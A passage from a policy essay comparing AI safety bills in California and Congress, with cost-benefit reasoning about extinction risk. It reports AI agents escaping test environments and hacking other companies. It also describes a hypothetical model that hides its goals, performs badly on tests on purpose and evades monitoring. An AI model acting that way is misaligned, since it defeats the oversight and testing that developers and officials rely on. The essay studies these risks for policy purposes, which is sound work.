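SB 11 is simpler, and Mowshowitz describes it as an outright moratorium. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. The article doesn't give the bill's number, but it seems to be SB 11. McNerney had already warned in a September press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity".

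A moratorium has to define what it forbids, though it needs no percentages. An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix an error in a training program is already using AI to improve AI, and few people would want to ban that. SB 27 partly avoids this problem by limiting the computing power used for research, whether people or AI systems do the work. But its delay still depends on distinguishing research from other internal uses.

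Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 proposal in Congress goes further than either Californian bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

An earlier Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, took a more conventional approach. Mitt Romney and four Republican, Democratic and independent colleagues introduced it in December 2024. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

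### Testing the premises

Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, and compensation would also fail after much smaller disasters. If an AI-designed virus killed 10 million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would total $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. The case for prevention over compensation therefore applies to very large disasters in general, though extinction differs from the others because nobody could learn from it.

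It is harder to say whether people would get a chance to learn beforehand. Swoboda and colleagues describe a common objection to fears of extinction, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument: people will have opportunities to step in before an AI system becomes unstoppable. Events in the summer of 2026 give this objection some support. Focal News reports that after experimental OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face and others, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or they had gained access to outside networks. None of these incidents caused extinction, and they have plainly influenced the new bills. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI, accusing it among other things of failing to disclose the breach and related incidents promptly. Lawmakers have little chance to respond to such incidents if the only people who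 know about them don't disclose them. Small failures by today's models may also be a poor guide to how a far more capable one would fail.

The distinction between limits and reports is sound, because a company can file a perfect report on a reckless project, while a cap would constrain the project itself. But nobody can enforce a cap on research computing without knowing where the computing power goes, which is why SB 27 contains both limits and reporting requirements.

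The weakest premise is that legislators who aim at smaller harms will leave out strong measures. SB 1047 defined critical harm partly by a figure of $500 million, yet it would have required a shutdown capability and forbidden the release of unreasonably dangerous models. The 2024 Senate bill concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, and it too would have required a federal review before a developer could bring a model to market. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, builds on SB 53 and would let the state suspend a model's training. SB 53 lacks such measures largely because Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before, and its casualty threshold had little to do with it. That threshold is "more than 50" deaths with no upper limit, so it also covers human extinction.

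Still, neither SB 1047 nor the Senate bill would have set a pace for AI research in general, and the three state laws do not set one either. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind those laws asked the leading companies to agree among themselves to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

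Cost is a better reason than habit to expect smaller harms to produce weaker laws. Suppose that a cap on research costs companies and their customers $20 billion a year in delayed products. If the cap only prevents one $1 billion disaster a year, it costs far more than it saves. If it also reduces the yearly chance of extinction by one in 10,000, it saves 800,000 lives a year on average, at $25,000 each. American safety regulators routinely accept rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. A legislature that refuses to consider extinction may therefore be unable to justify the cap. This supports extinction as a rationale for the law, but doesn't show that the law's trigger has to mention it.

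SB 27 suggests that it need not. The cap and the delay apply to any company above certain levels of spending and computing power, and the state does not first have to show that the company's models could kill a particular number of people. Becker presents the bill as consumer protection in the title of his announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. According to White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, he argued at the press conference that the bill would be worthwhile "even without catastrophic consequences", because of misuse and the risks to jobs, the economy and the environment.

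Naming the danger matters more when officials have discretion. Under SB 27, the Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the delay every quarter, and it could impose further limits after finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. To make such a finding, officials need to know what the law is meant to prevent. "Loss of control" is a more useful term here than "extinction", because officials can look for evidence of AI escaping its developers' control, as some models did in 2026, while extinction has no smaller instances for them to observe.

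### Disputed odds

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction rest on judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have not reached a consensus and that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But a nuclear war might leave billions of people alive, so this result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

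Whether the cap is worth its cost depends heavily on the estimate of how much it reduces the risk of extinction. If it reduces the yearly chance by one in 100 million, it saves 80 lives a year on average, at $250 million each, and looks far too expensive. It would roughly break even at a reduction of about one in five million, where each life saved costs $12.5 million, close to the value that American transport regulators use. Legislators can't use a survey or experiment to determine whether a bill's effect is above or below that threshold.

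Supporters can reply that the threshold is extremely low, and that only someone very confident that AI is safe, or that the cap would not work, could conclude that a bill falls below it. Druzin and colleagues add that the precautionary principle exists for exactly this kind of uncertainty. But tiny probabilities of enormous losses can seem to justify almost any rule, including rules that make matters worse, since a cap might also *increase* the chance of extinction by one in five million. A better reply is that a law built around loss of control can rest partly on incidents that have already happened, so the case for it depends less on a guess about how likely extinction is.

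### Research that moves elsewhere

The most obvious way a cap could increase the danger is by moving research to less careful developers. A Californian limit would not slow a Chinese laboratory with no business in the state. American companies might try to shift work to other states, or buy research from start-ups too small for the law to cover. This is why MIRI wants a treaty that would involve supervising computer chips around the world.

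Defenders of SB 27 see it as a way to delay dangerous AI developments. Lifland and colleagues hope for a delay of, "quite optimistically", a year or so at most, and that national and international rules might follow. California has unusual leverage because many of the leading companies are based there and could not easily move their staff. The bill is also meant to address competition between these companies. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the press conference, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". A limit that bound all five companies would reduce their fear of falling behind each other, but not their fear of falling behind other competitors.

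Congress could also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years, Newsweek reports. Supporters of state action once had to explain why they would not wait for a federal law. Mowshowitz no longer considers the call to wait credible, and Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress.

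### Broad powers and a change of mind

The power to set the pace of a whole industry is easy to misuse. An emergency office that revises the limits every quarter could favour a company with good political connections, or tighten the cap after a rival's lobbying. It could also set the wrong limits, since no government has experience in choosing how much research is safe. The worldwide controls on chips and algorithms that MIRI proposes would give governments far more power, including some power over what scientists may study.

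SB 27 contains some protection against abuse. The office would have to make findings before it could impose additional limits, and it might work with companies on alternatives first. The attorney general would have to enforce the law through the courts, and the penalties are civil. Mowshowitz also rejects the common charge that big companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors, pointing out that the meaningful restrictions would fall only on frontier laboratories. None of this guarantees that the office would choose sensible limits.

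Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that a badly run law is the smaller risk, though he does not argue that officials have become more competent. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project similarly wrote, in a post quoted by Newsweek, that full recursive self-improvement could possibly begin in 2027. Lifland and colleagues fear that even SB 27 would come too late. They see at least a 50% chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and one of them thinks the chance reaches 50% as early as May, a month after the cap would start.

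The case for the bill therefore depends unusually heavily on forecasts of when self-improvement will arrive. If it is a few months away, a clumsy limit may be better than a careful one that arrives in 2029. If it is ten years away, Mowshowitz's earlier worries regain most of their force, and California would have time to start with reports and learn what limit would be sensible.

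## The case for designing around defined, lower thresholds of harm

Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 around harms far smaller than extinction. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that SB 1047 addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that existential risks "are not the focus of this legislation". He had in mind "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)" harms, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

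Supporters of this approach think a law should name harms that a court can recognise and an engineer can test for. They add that safeguards against those harms also reduce the risk of extinction. People can agree with this without thinking extinction is impossible. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote that existential risks were not SB 1047's "direct concern", but he did not dismiss them.

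### Harms that courts and engineers can work with

Courts already know how to count deaths and add up losses, and judges have long applied the standard of reasonable care. Werbach explains in *SB 1047* that this standard would not have required developers to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. It is hard to see how a judge could apply the same standard to extinction, because almost any precaution would seem justified to a judge who believed in the risk and unnecessary to one who did not.

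Engineers face a similar problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities. A laboratory can give virology problems to people with no training, let half of them use the model, and compare the results, but no comparable experiment would show whether a model could end humanity.

The law is testable because it lists particular routes to harm, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a law aimed openly at extinction could contain the same list. The number in the statute adds little to testability, since the virology experiment would be the same whether the threshold were 50 deaths or 5 million. The number matters more to lawyers, who have to argue about whether a risk or an incident is large enough for the law to apply.

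Lessig calls SB 1047 a "protocol bill" because it would have made companies adopt and follow safety procedures without specifying the procedures. He compares its shutdown requirement to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, advocacy groups had pressed Wiener for harsher regulation, but he had rejected proposals to make companies obtain a licence before training a model.

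### Safeguards that serve both aims

The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed* lists safeguards ranging from securing a model before training to monitoring incidents after release. Most of them would also be useful to someone who cared only about extinction, as the table shows.

| Measure | Use against smaller, defined harms | Use against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Keeps criminals from copying a model and removing its safeguards | Keeps a model from copying itself to outside computers |
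| Dangerous-capability tests | Show whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks | Show whether it has the skills to escape control |
| Shutdown capability | Ends an attack that is using the developer's copies | Stops a misbehaving system, unless it can evade the attempt |
| Incident reports | Help officials prevent a repeat | Warn of loss of control while it is still minor |
| Filters on weapons questions | Block some attackers | Help against an engineered pandemic, but not against a model with harmful aims of its own |
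| Damages after harm | Compensate victims and deter carelessness | None once extinction has happened |
| Caps on AI research | Little, for the cost | Buy time before self-improvement |
| Refuges for survivors | Little | Let a small group rebuild |

The weights in the first row are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, so the developer can't shut down a stolen copy. Incident reports serve both aims because they cover near misses as well as disasters. Muehlhauser's *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* recommends a system like aviation's, in which regulators can track "close-calls" and keep many of the reports confidential.

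Both approaches can call for the same safeguards, but at very different strengths. Security that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service, or a model that is better at hacking than the people guarding it. A shutdown procedure that takes a day might be adequate for a slow fraud but useless against a system that spreads in an hour. A legislature that considers only the smaller harm might therefore choose the right safeguard but set the standard too low.

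Some supporters extend the argument to existing harms. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* recommends legal liability, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and human oversight of automated decisions. The center's sister group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. Human oversight fits the argument best, since a person who can overrule a biased decision may also notice a system behaving dangerously. The argument is weaker for training data. Checking data for bias could in theory help a developer avoid giving a model the wrong goal, but the two problems require different checks, and a company could do the first well without attempting the second.

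### What the lives of people now alive are worth

Strong safeguards are expensive, so their supporters have to show that they are worth the money. Some people who fear extinction justify them by appealing to longtermism, a concern for how humanity's long-term future goes. On one prominent version, extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future people from living good lives. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments can justify a great deal of prevention without this premise, using the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety.

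The analysis depends on the "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save, on average, one life. Shulman and Thornley's most cautious calculation has five steps:

1. A ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters costs less than $400 billion.
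2. It reduces the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
3. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
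4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the American years of life saved would belong to people already alive. Counting only those years, the benefit is still $517 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

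The most doubtful number is the one-in-1,000 reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and do not derive it from data, because no global catastrophe of this size has ever happened. On their cautious figures, the programme would break even at a reduction of about one in 1,600, which leaves a fairly small margin for error. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and that part would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by only one in 65,000. But the calculation covers a package of spending, so we cannot infer from it that any particular AI law would achieve even that smaller reduction.

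Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*, applies the same reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. The next step is to allow for how well the spending works. With deliberately low values, Jones multiplies three numbers:

- 0.01 for effectiveness, meaning that spending 1 per cent more reduces the risk by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its level;
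- 1 per cent for the risk itself;
- 180 for the value of a remaining life, measured in years of average consumption.

The product is 1.8 per cent, roughly the share of national income worth spending each year. In his full model, that share is usually at least 1 per cent for the next decade, and it averages more than 8 per cent across many combinations of assumptions. It can also be zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which they model as 1 per cent, society should give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption each year to avoid the danger.

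These calculations show that legislators can justify strong measures without counting future generations. But nearly all the benefit comes from preventing billions of deaths, so legislators still have to count the largest catastrophes to justify the cost, as with SB 27's cap on research computing.

Pandemics are a middle case that requires less guesswork. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another pandemic on that scale by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so the estimate is based partly on the historical record. A legislator who doubts every forecast about superintelligence could use this estimate to argue for testing whether AI models help people make pathogens.

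### What longtermism still adds

Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on longtermism because a government that weighed the loss of future generations above almost everything else would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. They also think such a government would gain surprisingly little extra safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports the most effective measures and each further measure has less risk left to remove.

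They illustrate this with an invented example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 per cent. Halving either risk lowers that by half a percentage point, but once a government has halved the first, halving the second lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

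Longtermism still matters for projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could live and later rebuild. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade the public to pay for these out of concern for future people. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. The idea may be more popular than it sounds, since 23 per cent of people in one survey they cite judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences.

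One can object that this draws the line in the wrong place. Many people would think it especially terrible for one generation to end humanity, as much out of loyalty to past generations as out of concern for possible future ones. A government could take that view into account without accepting unlimited costs. Shulman and Thornley's method partly allows for this, because they would count whatever citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments.

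### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an agreement "incompletely theorized" when people agree on what to do but disagree about why. Such agreements are useful when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, because governments with very different philosophies accepted the same list of rights. Scholars of AI policy have proposed such agreements between people who worry about today's harms and people who worry about extinction.

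SB 53 looks like an agreement of this kind. The California Assembly's committee analysis lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, with support from labour groups, civil society, AI safety groups and Anthropic. The Secure AI Project now sponsors SB 27, so at least one sponsor wants much stronger limits. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state data, and calls SB 1047 "heavy-handed". These groups probably disagree about the chance of extinction, but they could all accept published safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on them.

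An agreement like this can break down when circumstances change, because its members never settled what the law was for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Someone who supported the law as an early warning of loss of control would call that a serious gap, while someone who supported it because it was narrow might see the threshold working as intended.

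Another danger is vagueness, since almost everyone can agree that companies should develop AI responsibly without committing to anything. The method works only if the parties agree on specific duties, such as filing a report within 15 days. They can also settle on a modest measure when more argument might have led them to a better one.

### Trust but verify

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a version of this approach that puts evidence first. He asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and then commissioned a report from a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, endorsed no particular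 bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Because companies know most about their own models, the report argued, the state should rely on their expertise, require them to publish what they do, and give outsiders ways to check it.

Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations, simulated attacks and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred, so their evidence-based approach allows legislators to act before people die. They recommend whistleblower protections, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and want legislators to be able to change both the measure and the number. For example, a state that first based its threshold on computing power could switch to how many people use a model.

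Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around these recommendations three weeks later. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* quotes the group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss-of-control concerns had grown even since its March draft. The revised bill included loss of control over a model among the incidents to be reported. The group's cautious method therefore led California to cover one of the dangers that most concern people who fear extinction.

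In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the approach for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after SB 53 became law. They found that risks once considered hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns". Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a state may entrench bad rules if it acts too early or leave people exposed if it waits. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They call the law "a critical first step", but want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

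This is a sympathetic review. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 group, helped write the second. Even so, the first two items on their list are central to the law's purpose, because a law meant to produce evidence has a serious problem if officials do not hear enough about incidents. So far, California has also relied more on trusting companies than on checking what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had already argued that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

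### A model that hides its aims

The case for lower thresholds assumes that a dangerous test result or a smaller failure would reveal that a model could cause extinction before it did so. Shulman and Thornley describe how this assumption could fail. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and the model may learn a goal that earns the reward but isn't the one they intended. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the model still went to the right.

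That mistake was harmless and easy to see. A much more capable system with the wrong goal might understand that its developers would correct it if they noticed. It would then have reason to behave well in training and wait until AI systems were collectively powerful enough to defeat any human response. Until then, it could refuse to help with weapons, attack nobody, and pass every test for smaller harms, yet still be an extinction risk.

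Supporters of lower thresholds can reply that a good capability test measures what a model can do, regardless of its goals. A system able to overpower humanity would almost certainly be able to cause $1 billion of damage, because both require skill at hacking, deception and acting without help. It should therefore cross the lower threshold first, and the developer should take precautions even if the model has behaved perfectly. This reply fails if the model deliberately performs badly on the test. Developers can make that harder by training it to do well on dangerous tasks, but they cannot be sure they have seen its full ability.

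Besides tests, the laws include security and shutdown measures that could limit the damage from a model that had fooled its testers. SB 53 also requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them outside tests, so officials might learn of a failed attempt to evade monitoring. These measures would do little, however, if a system showed no visible failure until it was too powerful to stop.

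Writing "extinction" into the statute would not solve this problem, because a model that can hide its aims from a test for smaller harms can also hide them from a test for extinction. Legislators who take seriously the objection to relying on tests, at any threshold, could fund research into reading a model's aims from its internal workings, which Shulman and Thornley include in their programme, or impose limits like SB 27's that apply even to models that have passed every test.

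## The case for existing harms and for regulating uses

Two groups of critics object to designing frontier AI laws around either extinction or a billion dollars of damage. Campaigners against discrimination, surveillance and deepfakes want legislators to start with harms that people already suffer, and many of them think talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. Other critics, including several prominent computer scientists, want the law to regulate how people use AI and governments to make society better at withstanding misuse, instead of restricting models. The two groups often oppose the same bill, but they can disagree about how strictly to regulate uses. A campaigner may want strict rules on hiring software immediately, while someone who wants useful applications to spread may think there are already too many such rules.

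### Extinction talk as a distraction

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, compares AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953, tobacco executives met in New York and chose to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a better method, talking about how dangerous their products might become. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none stopped work. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of an open letter on extinction from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and praised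 the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. A few months later, by Kayser-Bril's account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru is similarly suspicious of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn the public about AI. Swoboda and colleagues collect such criticisms and restate them as the causal claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns politicians' attention to future problems. They find no evidence for the link to investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about extinction and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. They also point out that many academics and politicians with no stake in the industry signed the best-known statement on extinction.

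Kayser-Bril's evidence is a sequence of events, which does not show that extinction talk weakened the AI Act. Later events are mixed evidence that concern about catastrophe crowds out existing harms. The EU has delayed its rules on high-risk uses while its rules on systemic risk are in force, and Colorado has replaced its law on AI discrimination with a narrower one, which is roughly what one would expect if crowding out were happening. But Colorado's critics complained about the burden on innovation, and they would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Laws on catastrophe have met similar resistance. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. If companies raised the alarm to avoid regulation, they have had limited success, since three states now regulate them because of that alarm.

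Legislators can address both existing harms and catastrophic risk, as California's have. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the same month he signed two laws on the independent checking of AI systems for safety and legal compliance. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists other laws from the end of that month, which bar employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or dismiss someone, require developers of clinical software to take reasonable steps to reduce predictable bias, and strengthen protection for victims of deepfakes. Newsweek reports that the bills of December 2026 again combine the two subjects, pairing worker and consumer-data protections with limits on self-improving AI.

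Despite this record, extinction and existing harms may still compete for attention. Enforcing a law takes more staff and time than passing one, and the same attorney general enforces laws on both, so the two may compete for lawyers and investigators. Experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias, but they cannot show what a legislature would have done if extinction had never come up.

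Calling the future danger a "distraction" also assumes that it is small. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it is. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". The time legislators spend on extinction is mostly wasted if she is right, but it may be the best use of their time if she is badly wrong. Evidence that executives profit from the warning cannot settle this, because people with selfish motives are sometimes right. Critics who refuse to discuss the danger may also lose influence over the laws that result. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes this complaint about the political left, accusing it of ceding the debate to the right.

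### Newsom's objections to SB 1047

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he agreed with its author, Scott Wiener, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. It selected them by their cost and the computation that went into them, but he thought the question was whether to judge a system by its actual risks. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, without taking into account whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

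He also feared that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be at least as dangerous as the ones it covered. He was willing to consider a law for California alone, but it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He cited as examples of the right approach federal guidance then in preparation, his own agencies' studies of threats to critical infrastructure, and more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days.

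The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li also opposed SB 1047. Ng argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and not the underlying technology, which is close to Newsom's complaint about basic functions. But a general-purpose model has no single application. The same chatbot can correct a student's grammar and diagnose a failed virology experiment, and its developer cannot put safeguards on the second use without first finding out what the model can do. SB 1047 also would not have burdened each basic function separately, since a shop that used the chatbot to answer email would have had no obligations under the bill.

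Newsom was right about small models, but they call for another rule and are a poor reason to have no rule for large ones. His objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later, than to the bill he vetoed, because SB 53 leaves out specialised models of any size. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the veto message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, remarked that the bill's "safeguards and policies" mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. SB 53 kept those requirements and dropped the stricter duties.

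### Models that do damage during testing

A law that regulates uses applies only when somebody uses the system. Kuang describes incidents that alarmed California in 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies. No employer, bank or hospital was using the agents, so a regulator had no use to examine and nobody owed a consumer an explanation. A law like Colorado's would not have applied until after the damage. Legislators could cover such cases by listing a developer's own testing as a high-risk use, but they would then be regulating developers before release, as SB 1047 set out to do.

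Newsom has since moved a long way towards the bill he vetoed. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, he cited attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked his agencies to advise on four changes to state law:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers;
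- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to include a range of losses of control.

The resulting recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Covering all companies addresses Newsom's earlier complaint about size, but legislators will have to decide how much to require of a start-up with one small model. They will also have to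 persuade a new governor, because Newsom's term ends in January 2027.

Newsom's actions can be read as consistent, since he asked for evidence in 2024 and changed his policy when it came. But the evidence was break-ins, and supporters of SB 1047 had warned him about waiting. In a press release on the California State Senate's website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might arise quickly. It is impossible to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins.

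### Marginal risk

People who prefer to regulate uses often ask about a model's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what is already possible with search engines, textbooks and older models. If this risk is small, restricting the model achieves little, because a determined criminal will use something else. SB 1047 and SB 53 both include a form of this idea in their exceptions for information that is already public.

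Suppose 200 people a year try to make a dangerous virus, and 2 per cent succeed without AI, which means four attacks a year. One chatbot would raise the success rate to 3 per cent, and a much more capable one would raise it to 20 per cent. In either case, the state can require a filter that removes all of the chatbot's help, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which stops half of all attacks whatever tools the attackers used.

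| Attacks per year | Chatbot that adds little | Chatbot that adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 4 | 4 |
| Chatbot, no safeguards | 6 | 40 |
| Perfect filter on the chatbot | 4 | 4 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 3 | 20 |
| Filter and screening | 2 | 2 |

The chatbot that adds little has a marginal risk of two attacks a year, and screening does more good than even a perfect filter. With the more capable chatbot, the marginal risk is 36 attacks a year, and screening alone leaves 20 of the 40. A legislator therefore cannot choose between a filter and screening without testing what the model adds. California adopted screening in September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers' identities and check what they ship. The law will help against attackers who use small biology models, which California's frontier law does not cover.

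Marginal risk is easy to misuse because the baseline rises with each new release. Suppose five companies release chatbots one after another, and each raises the success rate of attacks by one percentage point. Every company can truthfully say that its own product adds only a point, but together the five raise the rate from 2 to 7 per cent, and successful attacks from four a year to 14. A regulator who compares each model with its newest rival will approve all five. Comparing them all with the tools available in one fixed year would avoid this, although a company could then fairly object that the other four chatbots would still be available if it withheld its own.

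The idea is also a much weaker argument against rules on loss of control. A textbook can help somebody hack a company but cannot hack one by itself. When an AI agent escapes from a test, hardly any of the danger existed before, so nearly all of the risk is marginal.

### Resilience against misuse

DNA screening is an example of resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand shocks, recover and adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience the centre of their policy advice in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. The word does not mean trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

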